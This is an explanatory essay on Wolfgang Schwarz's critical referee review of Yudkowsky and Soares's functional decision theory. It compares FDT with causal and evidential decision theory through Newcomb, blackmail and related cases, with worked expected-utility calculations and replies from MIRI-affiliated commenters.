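# Wolfgang Schwarz's review of functional decision theory and its influence on MacAskill's critique

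## What does functional decision theory say, and what was Schwarz reviewing?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh since 2017, is a philosopher who works on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. In 2018 he published a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, about a paper he had recently refereed for a philosophy journal he did not name. In the paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced the paper in *New paper*, Yudkowsky was a senior researcher there and Soares the executive director. Schwarz's post has no exact date, but its first comment is dated 19 January 2019.

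Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already been revised once and, in his view, still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He called their decision understandable. He doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers.

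He also wanted to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong. It has agents make choices he calls "insane", and Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for those choices don't persuade him. (*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) still quotes the word.) He says these objections were not a reason to reject the paper, since published arguments rarely convince him either. But he thought the paper fell short of a journal's ordinary standards. A paper should make a significant point, express it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments, and Schwarz thought this one did only the first. He thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made it publishable. He also denied that the editors rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5%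 of submissions.

In a reply to a reader in May 2020, Schwarz described a more modest position than that FDT is "wrong". He said he had claimed only that FDT is counterintuitive, that the arguments for it are unpersuasive, and that the paper he read presented an underdeveloped theory badly.

In a later post, *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz wrote that he is "generally happy" with causal decision theory, the leading view among those that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to replace, so he was not a neutral referee.

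### Causal and evidential decision theory

The theories in this dispute all start from expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. To evaluate an act, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability on the supposition that she performs the act, and adds up the results. Then she picks the act with the highest total. The theories disagree about how to understand "on the supposition that she performs the act", and Newcomb's problem is the standard case where different interpretations lead to different choices.

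An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. She can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a 99% success rate has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The contents are now fixed. The agent cares only about money, so dollars can stand in for utility.

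Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most likely. One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so an EDT agent values it at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is equally strong evidence that the box is empty, and its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing figure, which is a slip. The probabilities they use give $990,000.)

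Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Let *p* be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, because she also collects box A. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor nearly always predicts this, so she nearly always leaves with $1,000.

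### How an FDT agent chooses

An FDT agent also one-boxes, but for a different reason than an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in what the agent believes and observes and returns an act. The agent computes this function when she deliberates. A good enough predictor has in effect computed it too, perhaps by simulating her or by reasoning about how she reasons.

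Their example is two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both working out 6288 + 1048. Both display 7336, but neither display causes the other. The displays match because both calculators compute the same function, and if that function had a different value for those inputs, both would display that value instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. It also holds between an agent and an accurate simulation of her.

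Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidence doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

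FDT is the view that you should choose the output of your decision function that would give the best results wherever that function is computed or predicted. Levinstein and Soares (2020) define the theory by the same contrast in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper that did get published, in *The Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would be best, while other agents ask which physical action would be best.

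Yudkowsky and Soares write the difference from CDT as a pair of equations. Here is the one for CDT:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

And here is the one for FDT, which they number (4):

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

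*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for what she has observed, *V* for the utility she ends up with, and *a* for a candidate act. "Argmax" means "the *a* that makes what follows as large as possible". *G* is a graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent applies it by setting one node to a chosen value regardless of the arrows into it, recomputing everything downstream, and leaving the rest unchanged.

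A CDT agent sets the node for her physical act. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from that node to box B, so setting it doesn't change the probability that the box is full. An FDT agent instead sets the node for the output of her decision function. (The underlines mark the name of that output. She can reason about the output without knowing its value.) In her graph, arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction. When she sets the output to "one-box", the probability of a full box becomes 0.99 and the option is worth $990,000. When she sets it to "two-box", the probability becomes 0.01 and the option is worth $11,000.

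In this problem the FDT agent's numbers match the EDT agent's. They differ when a correlation has no shared function behind it. Suppose a lesion both gives people a taste for smoking and causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A simple EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although defenders of EDT dispute that their theory implies this. An FDT agent who likes smoking smokes, because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) distinguishes the theories the same way, by which non-causal correlations an agent should heed. Under CDT she should heed none of them, under EDT all of them, and under FDT only those that would change if her algorithm had a different output.

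Much therefore depends on the graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. They have no general method for inferring from observation which things depend on which functions, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is tied to the harder question of what it means to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't in fact have.

Schwarz writes that an FDT agent should consider what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were A, and what would happen if it were B. He adds that if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would two-box. This paraphrase is fair but looser than equation (4), where the node is FDT's output for one particular set of beliefs, one graph and one observation. Another FDT agent with somewhat different beliefs computes the function on different inputs, and whether her choice changes too depends on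 the arrows in the graph. The equation doesn't specify how similar two agents must be for their choices to change together.

### The twin and the transparent boxes

Schwarz introduces FDT through three cases in which, by his account of the standard view, it would be better to be irrational. One involves blackmail, and the other two are variations on problems that decision theorists have argued over for decades.

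In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets 5 years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other. A CDT agent in Twinky's place reasons that she can't affect the clone's choice. If the clone confesses, confessing gets her 5 years instead of 10, and if the clone stays silent, it gets her no prison instead of 1 year. So she confesses, the clone reasons the same way, and they serve 5 years each. An FDT agent reasons that the same function determines both choices. If its output is "confess", both get 5 years, and if its output is "stay silent", both get 1, so she stays silent. An EDT agent also stays silent, because her own silence is excellent evidence that the clone will stay silent too.

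FDT differs from both of its rivals, CDT and EDT, on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see what both boxes contain before she chooses. If she sees $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, taking both gets her $1,001,000 and taking only the second gets her $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both, and so does an EDT agent, since her choice is no longer evidence about what is in a box she can see into.

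An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because the observation *x* appears in equation (4) only in the name of the node, not as a fact to condition on. A CDT agent who sees a full box updates her probabilities and treats the million as settled. An FDT agent who sees a full box changes which output she is deliberating about, from "what I do" to "what I do on seeing a full box". She then evaluates that output by its effects across the whole problem, including its effect on whether the box is full. With a 99% reliable predictor, and assuming that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty, one-boxing on seeing a full box is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Schwarz is blunt about how odd it is that you can see the million and yet, according to FDT, that is irrelevant.

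Schwarz's statement of the problem leaves open a case that Yudkowsky and Soares's version settles. In his, the demon (his name for the predictor) fills the box if she has predicted that the participant will one-box. But the participant sees the contents before choosing, and may respond differently to a full box and an empty one. Someone might one-box if he saw the million and two-box if he saw nothing. The demon could then predict one-boxing and fill the box, or predict two-boxing and leave it empty, and she would be right either way. Schwarz's wording doesn't determine which she does. Yudkowsky and Soares have the predictor fill the box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*, and under that rule this person almost always finds the million.

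This difference affects what an FDT agent does when she sees an empty box. Schwarz treats the full and empty boxes as interchangeable. He works through the case with a full box in one place and an empty box in another, each time "without loss of generality", and he counts the empty box among the situations in which a CDT agent fares better. That is mistaken under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. The prediction concerns only how the agent would respond to a full box, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty, and an FDT agent takes it just as a CDT agent would. Schwarz is still right about the full box, where an FDT agent gets $1,000 less than she could have.

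One-boxing also appeals to people outside MIRI's circle in this case. In another post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reported that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class of his agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Few of them had been reasoning as EDT does. They thought that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there. Schwarz accepts that an agent who can bind herself before the prediction should do so, but he denies that this makes one-boxing right for an agent who is still free to choose once the boxes are in front of her.

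### Which version of the paper?

Most readers know the version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted online in May 2018. Schwarz read a manuscript that they had submitted to a journal and already revised once. Its wording was not identical to the public version, but much of it was clearly the same. For example, he quotes a passage in which they object to imagining the agent's physical action changing while her decision function stays fixed, and it matches the public text almost word for word.

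Another important passage differs between the version Schwarz quotes and the public version, which MacAskill quotes. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say where FDT is supposed to beat its rivals, and they restrict the claim to "fair" dilemmas. In the sentence Schwarz quotes, a dilemma is fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior" in it, and FDT "performs at least as well as CDT and EDT" in all such dilemmas. The public version mentions only "the agent's behavior" and makes a softer claim, that FDT "does appear to be superior".

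The words "and counterfactual" matter because, in the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent's winnings can depend on what she would have done with a full box she never saw. The wording in Schwarz's manuscript explicitly allows for that. It also commits Yudkowsky and Soares to a claim without exceptions, which a single counterexample would refute. So when one of Schwarz's complaints doesn't fit the public text, as with his remark about the empty box, he may have misread the paper or his manuscript may have been worded differently, and only someone with the manuscript could tell which.

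## Does the paper specify its theory and treat earlier work fairly?

Schwarz published six of the complaints from his referee report. One is about whether FDT agents do better than others, and the other five are about how clearly the manuscript set out FDT and how fairly it treated other theories. Readers can check them against the public text of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), although Schwarz refereed a different version.

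### Supposing an act or supposing a recommendation

Schwarz's first complaint is that the manuscript ran together two questions, "What would happen if I did A?" and "What would happen if FDT recommended A?" Suppose you see two transparent boxes, with $1,000 in box A and nothing in box B. By the ordinary rules of English, if you took only box B, you would get nothing. But if FDT recommended taking only box B, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put $1,000,000 there.

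(This example needs a predictor who responds to what you would do on seeing an empty box. Under the rule in the public text, a full box makes the same point.)

An FDT agent should ask the second question. Schwarz found that in much of the manuscript the two questions seemed to have the same answer, so that you should one-box because you would get a million if you did. But if FDT agents ask what would happen if they performed an act, then FDT is a special case of CDT as philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker and James Joyce formulate it, not an alternative to it. Its defenders would also need to argue that "if you took only the empty box, you would get a million" is true in English. Agents' long-run earnings have no bearing on that. Schwarz granted that when the predictor is very reliable, people can hear such a sentence as true by reasoning back from the choice to what she must have predicted.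 But the ordinary reading is still available, and it is the more natural one when she is less reliable.

Blackmail makes the difference clearer. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay. An FDT agent refuses to pay because, if her decision function outputs "refuse", she will probably never be threatened. In the scenario she imagines, then, she has nothing to refuse. If she were supposing that she refuses, that scenario would have to include a refusal, so she must be supposing only that her decision function outputs "refuse".

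Schwarz proposed repairing FDT by dropping all claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act A, and instead evaluating A in problem P by supposing that FDT outputs A in P. Equation (4) in the public text already does this. However, Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with a general formula for expected utility in which the agent supposes that she performs the act. They also still write that if a CDT agent had one-boxed against a perfect predictor, box B would have been full. They describe the imagined scenarios as tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, which suggests that they didn't mean to make claims about English. Editing the prose without changing the equation would be enough.

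### Supposing the impossible

The second complaint is harder to fix. A mathematical function has its outputs by necessity. If FDT outputs "one-box" for some input, then supposing that it outputs "two-box" for that input is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. This is a *counterpossible supposition*, in which we suppose something logically or mathematically impossible and ask what would then be the case. An FDT agent has to make one whenever she compares options, because the function has only one of the outputs she is comparing. Schwarz knew of no good model for such suppositions.

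Mathematicians seem to suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But in classical logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, we would have to accept that if it recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz wrote that FDT is "doomed" if counterpossible supposition works like this.

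He also doubted that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. Say the axioms of arithmetic entail that FDT outputs "one-box" for some input. When the agent supposes that it outputs "two-box", she presumably remains certain of the axioms, because if she no longer knows whether 0 = 1 she can't work out anything else. But a statement can't be less probable than another statement that entails it. Writing *P′* for her probabilities under the supposition, we get

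$$1 = P'(\text{axioms}) \le P'(\text{FDT outputs one-box}) = 0,$$

and no probability function can satisfy that.

It is also unclear how much the supposition changes. Suppose FDT in fact outputs B for problem P and B′ for a different problem P′. If an agent supposes that FDT outputs A for P, does FDT still output B′ for P′ under that supposition? If not, Schwarz pointed out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

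Yudkowsky and Soares's examples seem to need different answers to whether changing the output for one input also changes the output for another. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent has separate nodes for what she does on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. She changes the first and leaves her probabilities for the second alone. But they also describe an agent who hates the gym. Skipping a session is worth $1,000 to her, and getting fit is worth $1,000,000 but takes a few dozen visits. She goes today because, if today's decision is relevantly like next week's, she should assume that going today means going next week too. These decisions also have different inputs, but here changing one output has to change the other. Equation (4) doesn't specify which differences between decisions matter, just as it doesn't specify which differences between agents matter.

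### Joyce's representation theorem

In his third complaint, Schwarz objected that standard decision theories rest on general arguments as well as on intuitions about cases. One such argument is a representation theorem, which proves that we can describe anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions as maximising expected utility. Schwarz would have liked to know which of CDT's norms for preferences an FDT agent rejects. He considered a representation theorem for FDT optional, but the manuscript claimed that one already existed, because FDT could use the theorem in Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999).

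Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Joyce's theorem is general enough to cover their theory. In Joyce's view, CDT and EDT agree about how to value prospects once an agent has adopted a perspective, and disagree only about which perspective she should adopt when evaluating her acts. They say FDT just adds another option. A CDT agent's hypotheticals must respect causal constraints, and an FDT agent's must also respect logical constraints.

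But Joyce did put conditions on the perspective, and Schwarz argued that FDT conflicts with the first two in the statement of the theorem. One problem is that supposing an impossible output seems to make the agent's probabilities incoherent. The other is that an act can be false on the supposition that FDT recommends it, as with refusing the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares might avoid the second problem by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts, since "FDT outputs 'refuse'" is certainly true on the supposition that it does, but they would still have the first. They quote Joyce on how general his approach is but don't go through his conditions, so Schwarz has the stronger argument.

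### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. But they think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. People reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" (that is, only finitely many pairs of primes differ by two), even though either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. And FDT agents only need to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if FDT had a different output.

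The twin prime example shows that people can reason about a mathematical claim when they don't know whether it is true. But an FDT agent often has to suppose something she is almost certain is false. In Newcomb's problem, she expects to one-box and still has to work out what would happen if she didn't. Another of their examples fits this better. Mathematicians have proved Fermat's last theorem, but if it were false, we would expect elliptic curves to have different properties. That seems sensible, and nobody would add that there would be round squares. So people do seem to make useful counterpossible suppositions, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no rule for making them.

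The ready-made dependency graph in "Functional Decision Theory" rules out absurd consequences such as round squares, because setting a node only affects what is downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, it is also fairly obvious where the arrows should go. But whoever draws the graph must first decide what would change if the function had a different output, which is the hard part. In a 2022 comment, Schwarz wrote that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations while FDT is "still only a sketch".

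Schwarz also asked why the agent should suppose anything impossible when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent considers a list of other decision functions, asks how much utility she would get from using each, and copies the best. She could use a different function, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the output of her actual one. They argue that to keep the prediction in line with her choice, she has to imagine that her actual function behaves like the other one, which is again impossible.

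I don't think this answers Schwarz. It assumes that the predictor would still have modelled the agent's actual function even if she had been using a different one. But if the agent had been a different kind of person all along, the predictor would have studied that person and made a different prediction. That supposition is possible, and it is enough to recommend one-boxing.

His alternative does give different results when two agents have no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, perhaps because humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. Two agents could likewise arrive at the same decision function independently. If one had been a different kind of agent, the other would have stayed the same. For both to change, an agent has to suppose that the function itself has a different output. This may be a reason to make the impossible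 supposition, but only for someone who thinks that such strangers should treat their choices as linked. His alternative also needs a rule for how far back to carry the changes. If the agent in the smoking lesion problem supposes that she is the kind of person who smokes, and infers that she probably has the lesion, she is reasoning like an EDT agent.

### Demski on logical induction

MacAskill cited the coherence worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments by pointing to logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Classical probability theory requires an agent who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything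 they entail. With logical induction, she can still give a one in ten chance to a distant digit of pi being 7 until she works it out.

This shows that an agent can have orderly probabilities without knowing all the consequences of her beliefs, but Demski acknowledged that it doesn't show how to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have. He wrote that logical induction had so far produced only a kind of conditioning on the output, which is closer to EDT and agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. He thought the difficulty was serious enough to seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

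Demski didn't believe that any could. He argued that CDT has the same problem because physics is mathematics, so asking what would have happened if a physical event had gone differently is ultimately asking what would have happened if mathematics were different. Another commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by its state and the rules for how the state changes, then ask what would follow if we suddenly changed the state. The change might violate physical law, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He wrote that showing that CDT has to deal with the problem takes more than "physics is math".

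He didn't withdraw a similar point about EDT. An EDT agent who is a computer program might prove what she is going to do. Her other options then have probability zero, and it's unclear how she should condition on them. But this problem arises only for agents who can know their choices in advance, whereas FDT agents need counterpossibles for ordinary deliberation.

Demski also said that, as he understood it, FDT was an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories and was vague "partly by design". That may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe their contribution as a single simple decision rule, so a referee could reasonably ask for the details.

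### Earlier theories and rival theories

Schwarz's fifth complaint was that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals that the manuscript didn't mention. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent adopts the disposition that serves her best and then acts on it, even where another act would get her more. She therefore cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. Under Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, an act's rationality likewise depends on whether it comes from the best disposition to have.

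The public text has one sentence on work "reminiscent of FDT". It cites Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" but not his book, and it also cites the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, among others. Fisher isn't in the references. If Schwarz's complaint is that Gauthier is missing, it isn't quite true of the public text. But Schwarz wanted an explanation of how FDT relates to these theories, and the public text still doesn't give one. This matters because an agent can suppose that she has a different disposition without supposing anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares even say that FDT agents can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly", and a reader who knew Gauthier would want to know what FDT adds.

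Schwarz's sixth complaint is that the criticisms of CDT and EDT are mostly "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". He noted that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have defended EDT against medical cases such as the smoking lesion by arguing that such cases would have to be highly unusual. The public text is fairer than the complaint suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares boast in their abstract that FDT beats EDT on the smoking lesion, but they later call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

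They rely more on XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter, explaining that he sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. In the smoking case, defenders of EDT usually reply that an agent who notices her own desire to smoke learns nothing more from smoking. That reply doesn't help here.

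One disputed case for CDT is Ahmed's "Dicing with Death". Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicted you would choose, and you die if you meet him. For a small price you can buy a random coin, which he can't predict, and let it decide where you go. A CDT agent won't buy it, since she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so acts as if she already had at least an even chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares find this wildly irrational. They do discuss how Joyce and another defender of CDT, Frank Arntzenius, would handle such cases. But Schwarz replied that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets these cases wrong, and that he knew of no properly spelled-out case where it does.

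Schwarz also found outright mistakes, such as the claim that if an EDT agent is certain she will do something, EDT tells her to do it. He guessed that the reasoning had two steps. First, the alternatives have probability zero, so their expected utility is undefined. Second, any defined expected utility beats an undefined one. Many philosophers and mathematicians reject the first step, and he saw no reason to accept the second. In the public text, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that an EDT agent doesn't consider acts with probability zero.

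They also give an argument that doesn't depend on this. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so an EDT agent takes the $1. Taking the $100 has a positive probability here, so correcting the mistake wouldn't remove the objection to EDT.

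The other mistake was the claim that CDT agents also consider impossible scenarios, because they imagine a different act while holding their decision function fixed. Schwarz answered that when we imagine you one-boxing, we imagine your decision function outputting "one-box" too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT scenario to a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. But a calculator can break, and an agent's body can fail to do what her decision function outputs. Such a scenario isn't mathematically impossible, though it may be a bad guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares also formalise only Pearl's version of CDT, although they say any version with the same independence relations would give the same results.

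### The paper that a journal accepted

An anonymised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the companion paper that Levinstein and Soares published in 2020, addresses some of the complaints. They consistently have the agent suppose an output rather than an act, as Schwarz had recommended, and they leave out the claim about Joyce's theorem. But they treat earlier work no better, since they name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in one sentence and don't mention Fisher.

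They also have a new case against CDT, Death on Olympus. If you go to Aleppo or Damascus, you get 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if he isn't. If you climb Mount Olympus, you get 500 if he is there and −1 if he isn't. Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death predicts perfectly, so a CDT agent gets 0 and an FDT agent, who climbs, gets 500. This answers the charge that they only repeat old cases, though a causal decision theorist could still deny that climbing is rational. An EDT agent climbs too, so the case doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

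Joyce's Murder Lesion case also shows how much still depends on the graph. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and a fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A CDT agent can draw an arrow from the lesion to her act, but an FDT agent can't draw one from the lesion to the output of her decision function, because a lesion can't change what a mathematical function outputs. So Levinstein and Soares have to add that the lesion affects which of two algorithms a person has, and that each algorithm sometimes ignores FDT's advice. When FDT is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. They acknowledge that the correct answer could be different if the details were filled in another way.

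They also concede that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Without an account of counterpossibles, they say, FDT will remain "underspecified in important respects". The journal published a paper on FDT that left the central problem in Schwarz's second complaint unsolved.

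## Do agents who follow functional decision theory do better?

FDT may be incomplete, but it is clear what an FDT agent does in most of the standard cases, so we can still ask how well she fares. Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument for FDT is that it performs much better than its rivals across a range of dilemmas, but Schwarz doubts that it does.

### Blackmail

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a one-time payment of $1. A CDT agent pays, but an FDT agent refuses because the blackmailer seldom threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz clarified that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react but can be wrong, so an FDT agent might still receive a threat. He added that you are rationally certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone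 in the future.

Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares think you would be irrational to pay and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. (He later withdrew the word "insane" for the twin case, though he still thinks Twinky should confess.)

Intuitions about such cases also vary with the details. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and takes her to the city only if he predicts she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Many people think she should pay, although by then she is safe and he can't make her. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, where the most common view is that you should take both boxes. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

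A reader of Schwarz's post proposed a case less favorable to FDT, which Schwarz tidied up. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out beforehand that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9 because $20 − $9 = $11 is more than $10, even though he already has the $20 and she can't take it from him. This case also has the structure of the transparent Newcomb problem, but FDT's advice looks much less attractive without a rescue or a million dollars at stake.

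### Could an FDT agent receive the threat?

Some readers objected that Blackmail is impossible. One argued in a January 2019 LessWrong thread, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, that if the blackmailer only threatens people who will pay, nobody can receive a threat and refuse. That would be true if the blackmailer predicted perfectly, but Schwarz replied to a similar comment on his blog that he meant all his cases to allow for errors.

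Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for errors. In their Mechanical Blackmail problem, a computer program will publish information that costs the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. If the program wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after being threatened and knowing that the program mispredicted her. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100 on average.

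We can do the same calculation for Schwarz's case. Say that ruin costs $100,000, that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and that he threatens people who would refuse with probability *e*. Being disposed to pay costs $1, and being disposed to refuse costs *e* × $100,000 on average. So an FDT agent refuses only if

$$e \times 100{,}000 < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad e < \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

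At the 0.09% error rate from Mechanical Blackmail, refusing would cost $90 on average, so she would pay the $1.

A commenter called James made this point on Schwarz's post in October 2022, saying Schwarz was wrong to claim that FDT agents refuse even a $1 demand from a fallible blackmailer, because they pay if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz answered that an FDT agent would still refuse some possible blackmailer who is highly but not perfectly reliable. Both are right. James quoted Schwarz's first clarification without the words "but extremely reliable", so Schwarz may have added them later. Schwarz's example works with those words included, but it needs a blackmailer who wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000.

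Now suppose *e* is 1 in 200,000, and take a million people of each kind. The payers lose $1,000,000 in total. About five of the refusers receive a threat and lose $100,000 each, or $500,000 in total. Refusers do better on average, but those five could each have avoided their loss by paying $1. Heighn, a LessWrong writer who defends FDT, uses the average in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1* to argue that a near-certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros.) Schwarz thinks the average is irrelevant to someone who has already received the threat.

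In the January 2019 thread, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that outcomes can depend on things that never happen. Suppose a superintelligence gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess. Whether you get the money depends on a game that nobody plays. Similarly, a blackmailer predicts how someone who receives a threat would respond, and that person may be hypothetical. If you receive a threat and pay, you are almost certainly real. If you refuse, you are probably just a hypothetical version of yourself, and your refusal means that the real you never receives a threat.

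In May 2020 Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood what dxu meant, but he found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

Another reader in the thread considered a more literal version, in which the blackmailer makes his prediction by running a conscious simulation of you. If you don't know whether you are the simulation, and you care about the real person, CDT can also recommend refusing. With the numbers above, though, it would do so only if you were more than 99.999% sure that you were simulated, because refusing saves the real person $1 if you are the simulation and costs you an extra $99,999 if you aren't. If there is no simulation, dxu is mostly restating how an FDT agent evaluates her options, and Schwarz already rejects that way of evaluating them.

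### Procreation

In Blackmail, FDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents on average. Schwarz offers Procreation as a case where FDT agents do much worse. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not procreating, there is a significant probability that she wouldn't exist, and she would much rather have a miserable life than none. So she has the child if she follows FDT, whereas if she follows CDT she doesn't and has a better life.

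To see how likely her non-existence must be, we can use some illustrative numbers. Let non-existence be worth 0, a miserable life 10 and a happy life 100. Let *q* be the probability that she would not exist if FDT said not to procreate, and assume that she would certainly exist if it said to procreate. Then procreating is worth 10 to an FDT agent and not procreating is worth 100(1 − *q*), so she procreates when

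$$10 > 100(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.9.$$

A CDT agent takes her existence as given and compares 10 with 100, so she never procreates. With these numbers, a merely "significant" probability isn't enough for Schwarz's example. But he also says that she highly values existing, even miserably. If a miserable life were worth 90, any *q* above 0.1 would be enough.

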